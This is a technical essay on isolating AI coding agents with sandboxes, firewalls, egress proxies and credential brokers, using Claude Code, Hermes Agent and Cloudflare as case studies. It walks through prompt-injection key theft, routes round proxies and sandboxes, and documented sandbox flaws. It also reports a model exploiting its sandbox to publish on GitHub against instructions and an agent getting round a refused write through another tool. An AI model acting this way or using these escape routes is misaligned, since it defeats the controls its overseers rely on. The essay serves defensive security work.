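# Containing AI agents with network and system isolation they cannot change

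## Why limits on an agent are enforced from outside it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can run a command, edit a file or call an online service. Isolating an agent means running it in an environment that limits which files, processes and networks it can reach, with those limits controlled by a component the agent cannot change. Sandboxes, virtual machines, firewalls and proxies can all enforce such limits. Engineers built most of them long before language models existed, to run programs they had reason to distrust.

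*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The program that runs the loop is called the harness. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI are harnesses for software development. The harness sends the model a list of messages that begins with standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's request. The model returns text. If the text contains a tool call, the harness carries out the call, adds the result to the end of the list and sends the whole list back. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or when the harness reaches a maximum number of steps.

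The model only produces text, and the harness acts on it. By default, the harness acts with the full authority of the person who started it. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents of this kind with a textbook list of 116 operating-system mechanisms and found that 65 were missing, most of them protections.

### Three ways an agent does harm

An agent can do damage by mistake. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an incident with a model used inside OpenAI. After all its shell commands had stopped responding, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The command timed out before it took effect.

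Damage can also come through prompt injection, in which the agent reads text in a file, page or message and wrongly treats it as an instruction. The system prompt, the user's request, tool outputs and file contents all reach the model in a single list of messages, and Li and colleagues point out that the model cannot tell them apart. An attacker who can put text where the agent will read it therefore doesn't need an account on the machine.

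In the remaining case, the agent deliberately exceeds the limits people set for it in pursuing its task, without any attacker's involvement. OpenAI reports that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, while a newer model, trained for long tasks, often kept trying. Once, it was instructed to post results only to the chat service Slack, but the benchmark's own instructions asked for them on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published the results on GitHub.

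Anderson (1972) drew a similar distinction in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force. He observed that the controls in commercial computers existed "to contain accidents or errors", because their designers had assumed a friendly environment. His panel worried about a person with a legitimate account and permission to write programs, who could try to subvert the mechanism on which security depended. An agent with a shell is in that position from the moment it starts. A sensible threat model therefore assumes that the agent can write and run any program its environment permits, and makes no assumption about its reasons. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) contains a formal proof under such a model, which holds even if someone has injected or backdoored the agent, or if the agent breaks its contract on purpose. The proof assumes that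 the barrier intercepts every relevant action before the action takes effect.

### A test, a package and a branch

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads the project, runs the tests, edits some code, installs a package the fix needs and pushes a branch to a code host such as GitHub. One file in the project contains a hidden instruction telling any agent that reads it to collect passwords and keys and send them to an outside address.

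The job requires much less access than the developer has. The agent must read and write files in the project folder, reach the package registry, the code host and the model provider, and have a credential to push code. It doesn't need the rest of the developer's home folder, cloud keys or access to any other address on the internet.

When an agent installs a package, the installation often runs strangers' code with the agent's permissions. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) defines the agent as every process that runs for it: the model, the code that drives the model, and anything either one starts. By that definition, the package's install script is part of the agent, even though it never receives a prompt.

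Stolen keys could either go directly to the attacker's address or leave inside the pushed branch, which goes to a host the job requires.

### The reference monitor

The standard test for a barrier comes from the second volume of the Air Force study, Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972). A reference monitor checks every reference that a running program makes to data, to other programs or to devices, and compares it with what the user behind the program may do. It also checks the kind of access, so that permission to read a file does not become permission to write it. Anderson set three conditions for any mechanism that does this work:

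1. The system must always invoke it, for every program, including the operating system itself.
2. It must be tamper-proof. If a program or a person can alter it, nobody can vouch for it.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test, so that they can show it to be correct.

The condition about size was a response to the operating systems of the period, which ran to more than 100,000 instructions. So much of that code had unrestricted privilege that an error almost anywhere could defeat the protection, and the panel saw no practical way to check it all. Staged attacks did not help much either. Anderson noted in the first volume that every known team that had tried to break into such a system had succeeded, and a failed attempt would have left the system's security unknown. Engineers now call all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a barrier to hold the "trusted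 computing base", and they try to keep it small enough to check.

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder called the requirement to check every access "complete mediation". *Proof-Carrying Contracts* applies this to agents, stating that mediation is complete only if the agent cannot act without going through the check. A proxy that inspects every request it receives is not a reference monitor if the agent can send requests around it. Isolation blocks those other routes, so the agent can act only through requests that the proxy inspects.

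### One rule, four places to put it

Suppose the developer's rule is that nothing from the project may go anywhere except the registry, the code host and the model provider.

The developer can write this rule in the prompt as a standing instruction. It works only if the model follows it, and Pirch and colleagues warn that later text can override it. The hidden instruction can therefore compete with the rule on equal terms. The model may also forget the rule without being attacked, since OpenAI found its models worse at remembering instructions over long runs. Li and colleagues checked whether common defences meet Anderson's three conditions, and rules in the system prompt met none of them. Models do often behave well anyway. When Li and colleagues planted a false date in a note in one experiment, the agent checked the clock and made the right decision in all 30 runs. But that result depends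 on the model's behaviour, and the prompt has no effect on the install script.

A check in the harness is ordinary code, so it does not follow instructions in injected text. For example, Anthropic says Claude Code can stop before every push and ask the developer, if the developer sets that rule. But such checks can leave gaps. Li and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI in containers with no route to the internet, and in some runs replaced the model with a script so that the result depended only on the harness. They found checks in individual tools but none around the whole process. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder even in the most permissive mode, but in all five runs with a real model, the agent made the write through a different tool, in four of them after the refusal. The built-in page-fetching tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked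 the destination, but shell commands under all three harnesses did not go through such a check. In the permissive mode, all three agents could also write to their own settings files, though the researchers did not test whether the harness then adopted the change.

The scripted runs directly show where the checks sit, so that finding does not depend on the small sample of five runs per setting. In the example job, the harness can inspect the command that installs the package but not what the install script does next. Some harnesses hand the decision to a second model. In the same tests, these reviewers safely blocked the action whenever their replies failed, but part of the text they review still comes from the agent.

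Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* distinguishes permission modes, which decide whether a tool call runs, from isolation, which restricts what a command can access once it runs. The operating system enforces isolation on processes instead of tool calls. Its kernel, the core through which file accesses and network connections pass, applies the limits to a command, such as Anthropic's example of the package installer npm, and to everything the command starts. Under a suitable policy, the install script cannot read the developer's keys or connect to the attacker's address. A program would need a flaw in the kernel or the sandbox software to ignore the limits. The developer or an administrator can change them, and sometimes the agent can too. Anthropic warns that when file restrictions are off, a sandboxed command can widen its own access by changing settings that later commands load.

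Li and colleagues credit host sandboxes with meeting all three of Anderson's conditions, but this seems generous on the third. Their test asks whether someone can check the policy in advance, whereas Anderson asked whether people could check the mechanism, and a modern kernel is far larger than the systems his panel thought beyond checking. Designers who share this worry give each agent a virtual machine with its own kernel. Kernel controls alone also do not reveal which operation a web request performs, because programs usually encrypt the traffic, a limit that *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* acknowledges. For example, a download from the code host looks much like an upload to it.

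A firewall or gateway can enforce the rule from the network, outside the agent's machine. An agent that gained complete control of its own machine would still not control the firewall or gateway. Changing the rule would require administrator rights on the gateway, or a flaw in the gateway or in a service that the rule permits. Such flaws are a practical concern. After a 2026 incident involving its models and the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI described new network controls in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). These are designed so that the compromise of one workload or one supporting service does not by itself open access to the internet. A network rule also cannot block anything that never crosses the network. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) lists three such channels: writes to a shared file system on which another process acts, messages between local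 processes, and shared memory.

### A proxy that programs may skip, and one they may not

An egress proxy is a server outside the sandbox that checks outgoing traffic. Whether it is a barrier depends on how traffic reaches it. *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, by an engineer who writes as simedw, describes three arrangements.

The simplest way to route an agent's traffic through a proxy is to put the proxy's address in environment variables inside the sandbox. Most programs read these variables and use the proxy, but nothing forces them to. A program that ignores the variables and opens its own connection can reach any address.

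A better arrangement puts the agent on an internal container network with no default route to the outside, and connects the proxy to both that network and an external one. This still leaves gaps. The sandbox can look up internet names, and a lookup can carry a little data out. The sandbox may also be able to reach services on the host machine. Firewall rules for IPv4, the older internet protocol, don't apply to IPv6 traffic.

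In production, simedw's team adds firewall rules outside the sandbox. The rules allow traffic only to the proxy's address and port, and drop everything else, including name lookups. The proxy looks up names itself and refuses any that resolve to a private address, so an approved name cannot lead to an internal service. Programs still use the environment variables to find the proxy. If the agent deletes them, some software stops working, but no new route opens. This works only if the sandbox has no privilege to change the host's firewall.

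Forcing the route controls where the agent's traffic goes, but not what the agent can do there. A firewall that allows traffic to the code host allows every operation on it, with any credential. If the proxy decrypts the traffic, it can allow reads from public repositories while blocking writes to private ones. It can also act as a credential broker, which inserts the real key into outgoing requests so that the sandbox holds only a placeholder. In the example, if the agent obeys the hidden instruction and searches its environment for the code host key, it finds only the placeholder, which is useless elsewhere.

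### The confinement problem

When the agent's traffic is forced through a set route and can reach only a short list of destinations, none of it goes directly to the attacker's server. But any secret the agent can still read may leave in the branch, and simedw concedes that data can get out through permitted destinations.

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the general difficulty. A customer runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program passes the data to no one else. Lampson listed the leaks he could think of. The program might keep the data until its owner next called it, write the data to a file, or send a message to another process. It might also encode a few bits in the bill for its services, or vary the load on the machine in a pattern that another program could detect. Lampson sorted these into storage, legitimate channels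 such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication.

The first rule in Lampson's "A Note on the Confinement Problem" is total isolation, which forbids a confined program to call any other program. Lampson thought this rule sufficient but "quite impractical". He replaced it with transitivity: if a confined program calls another program that is not trusted, the called program must also be confined.

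Both rules apply to the agent. Cutting off the network entirely would stop the leak, but it would also stop the agent from installing packages and pushing code. Transitivity matters for the package registry and the code host, because the confined agent calls both and the developer confines neither. If either service can reach a system that the agent is forbidden to reach, the agent may reach that system through it, which engineers call transitive access. The developer has to trust these services roughly as Lampson's customer had to trust the operating system.

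The branch is a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense. His remedy for such channels was masking, in which the customer determines what goes into them. In the example job, the developer, or a program following the developer's specification, would decide what the branch contains before it leaves. Reading every change is slow, and a reader can miss a disguised key. The proof in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* does not cover content hidden inside permitted messages. For covert channels, Lampson expected full enforcement to take substantial resources, and he suggested a less demanding option for customers who could accept some leakage, which was to limit how much each channel can carry.

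### Containment, monitoring and alignment training

Containment determines what an agent can reach. Monitoring lets people or other programs see what it does, and alignment training shapes what the model tries to do. OpenAI treats the three as separate safeguards and classes containment as a security measure. Despite its name, a reference monitor is a form of containment because it can block access.

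In the example job, alignment training makes the model more likely to carry on with the test after reading the hidden instruction, but it has no effect on the install script. Monitoring might catch a search through the files for keys, if someone acts on the alarm in time. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system surfacing a concern. For the most serious alerts, the company expects staff to pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A push to a code host can finish in seconds. The company estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it watches. A leak may also be hard to detect afterwards because, as Lampson remarked, it generally leaves no sign, unlike a program that does its job badly and leaves wrong results as evidence.

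Containment acts before harm occurs, but without information about an action's purpose. *Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor on the host that receives every input and output of an agent, has this limitation. Whether an action is authorised often depends on an intention that nobody can specify in advance, so a monitor that can only allow or refuse will either block some legitimate work or let some attacks through. The problem is worse in long runs. OpenAI found cases in which every step looked acceptable by itself but the sequence led to something nobody would have approved, so it built a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it.

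## Claude Code: a sandbox on the developer's own computer

Claude Code's sandbox runs on the same computer as the agent and the developer's files. It needs no container or virtual machine because the operating system applies the limits to ordinary programs. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap, which can isolate a program without administrator rights, and on macOS it uses Seatbelt, a sandboxing framework built into the system. An open-source package called sandbox-runtime controls both. Anthropic released the package with *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), partly to spare developers constant permission requests.

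The sandbox is off until the developer turns it on. It also works in WSL2, the Linux environment inside Windows, but on Windows itself Claude Code runs commands without it. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, an outside assessment of the package, notes that a Windows version is in alpha.

### From the model's request to the kernel's decision

Suppose the agent in the example job decides to install the package it needs. The model returns a tool call containing a shell command, `npm install` followed by the package's name. Before running the command, Claude Code, as the harness, checks it against the developer's permission rules. In auto-allow mode, Claude Code approves most sandboxed commands without asking the developer, while in regular mode it follows the usual permission process. Both modes apply the same file and network limits.

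Claude Code then checks whether the command should run in the sandbox, since some settings exempt commands. If it should, Claude Code merges the paths and domains from its settings files into one policy and starts the command under that policy.

On Linux, bubblewrap sets up the policy using namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a group of processes its own view of part of the system. In the view given to npm, the project folder is writable and most other folders are read-only, so the kernel lets npm write to the project folder but returns an error if it tries to write to the developer's home folder. On macOS, npm has the ordinary view of the folders, but the kernel checks each operation against Seatbelt's rules and blocks any that they forbid.

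Next, npm starts the package's install script as a new process. The script and every program it starts inherit the limits. When npm finishes, Claude Code returns the output to the model, along with the name of any host the sandbox blocked.

### The network half

A sandboxed command on Linux runs in a network namespace with no connection to the developer's network. It can send traffic out only through a Unix socket, which processes on the same machine use to exchange data. A relay program called socat carries the traffic through the socket to a proxy that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. On macOS, the command shares the computer's network, but Seatbelt by default blocks all connections except those to the proxy's local port.

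Environment variables give the proxy's address. As in simedw's production arrangement, a program that ignores them has no other route to the network. Anthropic lists plain ssh and most database drivers among the programs that therefore cannot connect, even to a host the developer has allowed.

The proxy compares the hostname in each request with lists of allowed and denied domains. The allowed list starts empty, so Claude Code normally asks the developer the first time npm tries to contact the package registry. The developer can allow the host for the session or permanently. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing* in May 2026, a command that needed a new host fell back to the regular permission process. Such a command now stays in the sandbox while it waits for a decision.

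For the example job, the developer has to allow only the registry and the code host. The model provider does not have to be on the list, because the harness contacts the model from outside the sandbox.

The kernel only ensures that traffic goes to the proxy, and the proxy decides which domain names to allow. The trusted computing base for the network half therefore includes the proxy's code as well as the kernel. Since version 2.1.284, the proxy has also refused most hostnames that resolve only to the developer's own machine or to the address where cloud servers publish their credentials. It still connects to an allowed hostname that resolves to another machine on a company's private network.

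### What a command can read and write

By default, a sandboxed command can write to the folder where Claude Code is working, any folders the developer has added, and a temporary folder. It can read almost everything on the computer. Anthropic warns that this includes files containing credentials, and the sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to hide. To hide them, the developer must name them or turn on a setting that blocks commands from reading the home folder and other places where users keep files. Newer versions can also give commands a placeholder instead of a real key.

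By default, Claude can modify files only in specific directories but can read files outside them. In its original announcement in 2025, Anthropic described file isolation as stricter, writing that it "ensures that Claude can only access or modify specific directories".

Some files stay read-only even inside the project folder. They include Claude Code's settings, the startup files that a shell runs when it opens, the configuration folders of common code editors, and Git's configuration and hooks. A program outside the sandbox may later load or run what these files contain. A Claude Code hook, for example, is a command that the harness runs automatically at a set point in a session, with the developer's full access. If the install script could add a hook, it could run its own code outside the sandbox. The developer can remove this protection only by turning off file isolation altogether, not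 by adding a rule that allows writing to a folder.

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Anthropic argues that the sandbox needs both network and file isolation. Without network isolation, a compromised agent could send out the developer's SSH keys, which give access to other machines. Without file isolation, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

Suppose the package's install script in the example job is malicious and only the file limits are on. The script can read an SSH key, because the default limits apply to writing, and it can send the key to the attacker. Stricter read rules would protect the key, but the script would still need to read the project, which may be confidential.

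With only the network limits on, the script cannot contact the attacker, but it can change a shell startup file. The next time the developer opens a terminal, the shell runs the added instructions outside the sandbox, with ordinary network access. Developers have been able to use the network limits alone since version 2.1.216, and Anthropic advises this only for work they trust not to widen its own access.

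With both halves of the sandbox on, these two attacks fail, but the script can still hide the key in the branch that the agent pushes. It can also alter the project's code or tests, which have to be writable, so that its changes run when the developer later runs them in an ordinary terminal. Anthropic acknowledges that an agent with network access can leak whatever it can read, and that one with write access to a project can change its code.

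Both kinds of limit are therefore necessary, but they may not be enough. The claim in the 2025 announcement that the sandbox fully isolates even a successful prompt injection was too strong. The current documentation more carefully describes the sandbox as a way to reduce risk, not a complete boundary. Under the default rules, the file limits don't stop a command from reading a key, so only the network limits keep the key from being sent out. Hiding credentials from commands is therefore probably the most useful change a developer can make.

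An internal exercise in February 2026 shows why the model cannot be relied on to fill the gap. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and the agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network traffic could have stopped it.

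The network limit is still weaker if the proxy prompts the developer to approve unknown hosts, because the developer has just been fooled. The strictAllowlist setting, introduced in version 2.1.219, blocks unknown hosts without prompting.

### Tools outside the boundary

The built-in sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. Claude Code's own tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages run outside it. Hooks and local MCP servers also run outside it, with the developer's full access. MCP servers are programs that give an agent extra tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol.

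Claude Code's sandbox settings do not apply to its built-in tools. If a developer uses a sandbox rule to stop commands from reading a key, the file-reading tool can still open it. Likewise, the sandbox's list of allowed domains does not limit the page-fetching tool. Both tools follow permission rules, which Claude Code checks itself. Permission rules also apply to sandboxed commands, because Claude Code adds the rules' paths and domains to the sandbox policy. A developer who wants to hide a key from both commands and the file-reading tool should therefore write a permission rule.

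In the example job, the hidden instruction might lead the agent to open the key with the file-reading tool. The kernel would apply no sandbox limit to that read, so only the permission rules could prevent it. If they didn't, the key would become part of the conversation that the harness sends to the model, and the agent could write it into a project file.

Anthropic says the built-in sandbox alone is not sufficient for fully unattended work. The problem is most serious in bypassPermissions mode, where Claude Code acts without asking first. In that mode, the sandbox's proxy also lets commands reach hosts that are not on the allowed list, unless the developer or an administrator has locked the list.

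### Putting the whole process inside

To close the coverage gap, users can run Claude Code itself inside a boundary, along with its tools, hooks and local servers. Anthropic describes several ways to do this.

| Environment | What it contains | Kernel | Network limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Built-in sandbox | Shell commands and their child processes | Shared with the developer's computer | Proxy that checks hostnames |
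| Sandbox runtime | The whole Claude Code process | Shared with the developer's computer | The same kind of proxy, with no access until the developer allows it |
| Development container | The whole Claude Code process | Shared with the container's host | Firewall, in Anthropic's example |
| Virtual machine | The whole Claude Code process | Its own | Whatever the developer or provider sets up |

The sandbox runtime is the package behind the built-in sandbox, and developers can also run it on its own. It applies bubblewrap or Seatbelt to the entire program, so it adds little overhead. But this puts the harness inside the boundary, so the developer has to allow traffic to the model provider. Claude Code must also be able to write to its own configuration folder, where a compromised session could leave settings that take effect the next time the developer starts Claude Code without the runtime.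 Anthropic advises developers to deny writes to the particular paths from which Claude Code loads configuration.

The runtime protects some sensitive files automatically, but less thoroughly on Linux than on macOS. On macOS it checks each write as it happens, while on Linux it lists the files to protect at launch, so the list does not cover a repository that the agent creates or downloads later. Anthropic still calls the runtime a beta research preview and recommends reviewing anything an unattended session has created.

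A development container is a Docker container that the code editor manages and that holds Claude Code and the project. It can make reading files safer as well as writing them, because the developer's home folder is absent unless someone mounts it. Anthropic publishes an example with a firewall that blocks every destination the developer has not approved, and considers such a setup suitable for unattended work. The developer has to check which folders and credentials the container can reach. An organisation that wants everyone to use the container must enforce that with other software, because Claude Code can also run outside it.

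A virtual machine gives the strongest separation of the four, because the agent does not share a kernel with the developer's computer. It takes more work to set up, though Anthropic offers cloud sessions that run in virtual machines it manages.

### Settings that let a command out

Some programs do not work in the sandbox, and Claude Code has several ways to run them outside it. If a command fails, the model can ask to run it again with the sandbox turned off. The permission mode determines who approves the request. The approver may be the developer or, in auto mode, a second model that reviews actions. In bypassPermissions mode, the retry normally runs without approval.

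A permission rule can also approve the retry. For example, a rule that allows every use of a particular download tool also allows its use outside the sandbox. Anthropic recognises that this design is weak because a process with full access decides, command by command, whether to apply the sandbox, and a persuasive injected prompt or a tired developer's click can lead it to make an exception. With the retry available, the sandbox does not meet Anderson's first condition, that the system must always invoke the check. Strict sandbox mode removes the retry.

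The developer can also exempt commands in advance, and the example job may require it. On macOS, pushing a branch over SSH fails inside the sandbox even if the code host is on the allowed list. The developer can switch the project to HTTPS, which works through the proxy, or exempt Git's network commands, which can then reach any host. Anthropic also warns about exempting a tool that acts on project files, because the agent can write such a file and then run the tool on it with the developer's full access.

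The sandbox may also fail to start, for example because bubblewrap is missing. By default, Claude Code then runs commands without the sandbox. A developer who needs a firm barrier has to turn on strict mode and set Claude Code to exit when the sandbox is unavailable.

On Linux, blocking Unix sockets requires an optional kernel filter that the developer installs separately. The filter matters because some local services accept powerful commands through these sockets. Access to Docker's socket, for instance, effectively gives control of the whole computer.

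Many of these settings are in files on the same disk, and some are in the project itself, where a stranger may have written them. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run before the developer had agreed to trust a project. In the most direct case, Claude Code loaded a hook from the project's settings at startup. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait until the developer accepts the trust prompt before it reads and runs a project's configuration.

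Since version 2.1.285, a project's settings can no longer restore the unsandboxed retry if the developer has turned it off in their personal settings. Administrators can also impose sandbox settings that a project's files cannot loosen.

### What a domain rule cannot judge

The built-in proxy does not normally decrypt traffic, so it can check which host a command requests but not what the command sends there. Allowing the code host for a push therefore allows every other use of that host. The command also supplies the host name, so the name can be misleading. Anthropic warns of domain fronting, in which a connection appears to be for an allowed site but reaches a different one at the same hosting provider. An experimental setting decrypts traffic, but only to insert credentials, so a developer who wants to filter content has to supply a separate proxy.

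Anthropic now treats each entry on an allowlist as permission to use every function available at that domain, because of a flaw found in another product, Claude Cowork, which runs an agent's code in a virtual machine for office work. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs in order to work. Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a second proxy that accepts requests to the service only if they carry the session token issued to that virtual machine. The lesson also applies to developers who run all of Claude Code inside the sandbox runtime, because they have to allow the same service.

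### Documented flaws

Two flaws were in the network isolation. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) records that sandbox-runtime did not properly enforce network limits when the policy listed no allowed domains. A developer who allowed no sites could therefore get less protection than one who allowed a few. Anthropic fixed this in version 0.0.16.

The other was a mismatch in how the proxy and the operating system read a hostname. The proxy approved a specially formed name as belonging to an allowed domain, but the operating system connected to a different host. According to Хакер's *Anthropic исправила проблему обхода песочницы в Claude Code* (2026), a Russian press report, the researcher Aonan Guan found that the flaw had existed since the sandbox's public release in October 2025. Anthropic said it had discovered the problem before Guan reported it. It released a fix at the end of March 2026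 but published no security advisory. Guan objected that people with a broken sandbox believe they are safe, unlike people without one, who know they are unprotected.

Most of the other documented flaws involved files that both sandboxed and unsandboxed programs could use. *CVE-2026-25725 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a Linux flaw that left one of Claude Code's settings files unprotected if the file did not exist at startup. A sandboxed command could create the file and add a hook that would later run outside the sandbox. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.2. Current versions on Linux protect a missing file by putting an empty, read-only one in its place while a command runs.

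In a later case, the sandboxed command and Claude Code could together write outside the project without permission, though neither could do so alone. According to secualive.jp's *CVE-2026-39861*, the command could create a link leading out of the project, and Claude Code's unsandboxed process would follow it when saving a file. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.64. OSV's *CVE-2026-55607* describes another flaw involving links on macOS, in Claude Code's handling of Git worktrees (extra working copies of a repository). Version 2.1.163 fixed it. The problem seems to have recurred, since *Claude Code below 2.1.251 let code in its Bash sandbox redirect an Edit* (rulestack, 2026) reports a similar weakness in the file-editing tool on macOS.

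These file flaws arise because the sandbox covers only part of Claude Code. Sandboxed and unsandboxed processes work in the same folder, and an unsandboxed process can be led to act on what a sandboxed one has left there. Putting all of Claude Code inside one sandbox would probably have prevented at least the link flaws from giving access to files elsewhere on the computer.

None of the flaws described here was in the kernel. That fits Anthropic's experience across its products, where established isolation software has been dependable and a proxy the company wrote itself has failed. The shared kernel is still the weakness with the worst consequences, because it enforces both the file limits and the network isolation. A program that took control of it would escape both and could reach the developer's entire computer.

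## Hermes Agent and Cloudflare: a proxy that holds the credentials

Hiding a key from sandboxed commands works only if the job doesn't need that key. In the example job, the agent must push a branch, so something has to present a key to the code host. If the key is in the sandbox, whoever controls the agent can copy it and use it from another computer, where none of the sandbox's limits apply. The copy works until it expires or someone revokes it, even if the developer deletes the sandbox.

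A credential broker avoids this by keeping the key outside the sandbox. Loganathan (2026) argues in *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes* that an agent needs "the effect of the credential" but does not need to hold it. Several companies now build brokers into egress proxies.

### One request through Hermes Agent's proxy

Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, can run an agent's shell commands in a Docker container on the developer's computer. According to Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)*, this container normally holds the developer's real API keys, and a prompt-injected agent could read them and send them out. Developers can turn on iron-proxy, an open-source proxy that keeps the keys on the host. Hermes then gives the container a placeholder for each key, a string that the API itself would reject.

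Suppose the agent writes a script that calls OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many language models. The request goes through these steps:

1. The script looks for its OpenRouter key in the usual environment variable, finds the placeholder and puts it in the request's Authorization header.
2. Other environment variables give the address of iron-proxy, so the script asks iron-proxy to open a connection to OpenRouter.
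3. iron-proxy checks OpenRouter's hostname against its allowlist. If the hostname were not on the list, iron-proxy would refuse and name the host in its error message.
4. iron-proxy creates a certificate for OpenRouter's hostname and presents it to the script. The encrypted connection now ends at the proxy, which can read the request.
5. iron-proxy finds the placeholder in the header and replaces it with the real key.
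6. It encrypts the request again, forwards it to OpenRouter and records it in a log.

Like simedw's proxy, iron-proxy by default also refuses to connect to private addresses, even through an allowed hostname.

Hermes uses environment variables to send the container's traffic through iron-proxy. Nous Research says in its documentation that all traffic takes this route, but also acknowledges there that a program can bypass the variables. A program that did so would have only the placeholder, so the real key would stay safe, but the allowlist would not apply and the program could send the project's files to any address. Many programs would fail if they tried, because the container's settings make them trust only the proxy's certificates, but a program that brings its own list of trusted certificates could succeed. To enforce the allowlist too, the developer needs forced routing, such as simedw's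 firewall rules.

Programs also skip proxies by accident. A Hermes user writing at gouthamve.dev found that a library for the Matrix chat network never sent its requests to the proxy because it did not read the proxy setting.

Hermes replaces only keys for services that run language models, so as documented it would not broker the code host key in the example job. Some keys for Amazon's and Google's clouds stay in the container if they are present, as do any credential files the developer mounts there. However, if the proxy is not running, Hermes by default refuses to start the container rather than start it with the real keys inside.

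### The certificate authority

On an encrypted web connection, the server proves its identity with a certificate, and the client accepts it if an authority the client trusts has signed it. This normally stops anyone in between from reading the traffic. iron-proxy has to read the traffic, so Hermes creates its own certificate authority and makes most programs in the container trust it. iron-proxy can then sign a certificate for any hostname. The private signing key stays on the host, in a file that only the developer's account can read.

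A thief who had this private key and could redirect the container's traffic could impersonate any website to the programs inside, though they could not use the key to call OpenRouter. They could read whatever the agent sent, including project files, and put false text in the replies, which would be another way to inject prompts. Nous Research accepts that the placeholders would then no longer be a meaningful boundary. The certificate lasts ten years and the developer has to replace it by hand, so an unnoticed theft could stay useful for a long time.

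Other designs limit this damage by making the authority temporary. The network company Cloudflare creates a new authority for each sandbox it runs. Its *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) says that the private key never leaves a process beside the sandbox and that sandboxes never share a key. If that is right, a leaked key would expose only one sandbox, for as long as it ran. fnox, a tool that manages developers' secrets, also creates a temporary authority for each run and, according to its *Credential proxy*, keeps the private key only in memory.

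The broker is a more valuable target than any one sandbox because it holds every key in usable form, and it becomes part of the trusted computing base. Nous Research notes that another program running under the same account could read the keys from iron-proxy's memory. Nous Research's *Egress proxy internals* requires that iron-proxy receive only the keys it has to insert and a few basic settings. This reduces what such a program would find, but anyone who takes over the host still gets everything.

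For the same reason, a broker cannot replace a sandbox. fnox starts the agent as an ordinary program under the developer's account, so the agent could ignore the proxy or fetch the real keys from wherever fnox gets them. The fnox documentation tells developers to put untrusted agents in a container or virtual machine that can reach the network only through the proxy.

### Credentials for requests that carry none

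Cloudflare runs its sandboxes on its own servers. In April 2026, it added outbound handlers, which are short programs that customers write to process web requests leaving a sandbox. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) gives an example in which an agent sends a request to a private code host without a credential, and the handler adds the credential and forwards the request. The handler knows which sandbox sent the request, so each sandbox can have its own credential. Cloudflare says the handler adds very little delay because it runs on the same machine as the sandbox, but gives no measurements.

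Cloudflare intercepts the traffic, so a program cannot avoid the handler by ignoring environment variables. However, according to Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic*, this covers only web traffic on the two standard ports. A container can send other traffic to the internet unless the customer turns that access off. With access off, Cloudflare refuses all other traffic except name lookups, which go only to its own servers. Cloudflare says this prevents data from leaving through name servers of the agent's choice. This claim may be too optimistic, because a trusted name server normally forwards the lookup, with any data in it, to whoever runs the domain.

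Placeholders suit the many client libraries that will not start without something that looks like a key. With Cloudflare's method, which attaches the key to requests, the agent's code does not have to handle credentials, but any program in the sandbox, including the package's install script, can use the key just by contacting the right host. A program has to know a placeholder to use it, but the programs in a sandbox usually share the environment variables that contain it. BoxLite, whose sandboxes use placeholders, warns that a placeholder is "not an authorization boundary", since code inside can use the key's permissions at any allowed host.

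Cloudflare's customers can also change the rules while a sandbox is running. In Cloudflare's example, the sandbox can reach GitHub and the npm registry while it downloads code and packages, but cannot make any web requests after that. For the example job, the developer could open the registry only for the installation and the code host only for the push. The install script would then be unable to push anything while it ran, though it could leave behind a file or process that acted later.

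When an agent works for many people, each user may need a separate token. In LangSmith, a platform for building agents, if the proxy has no stored credential for a request, it contacts the operator's own login service at an address the operator has chosen, and the service returns the headers to add. The proxy stores them for a set time. If the service fails or returns a malformed response, the proxy refuses the request. Loganathan says this setup keeps long-lived tokens, including those used to obtain new ones, out of the sandbox.

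### Three ways to push the branch

Suppose the developer has a token that covers all their repositories and never expires. They could put it in the sandbox, replace it with a brokered token for one repository, or add broker rules that limit which requests may use the token.

| Arrangement | If someone copies what the agent holds | What the agent can do at the code host |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broad, long-lived token in the sandbox | The copy works anywhere until someone revokes it | Anything the developer's token allows, in every repository |
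| Brokered token for one repository | The copy is useless away from the broker | Anything the token allows in that repository |
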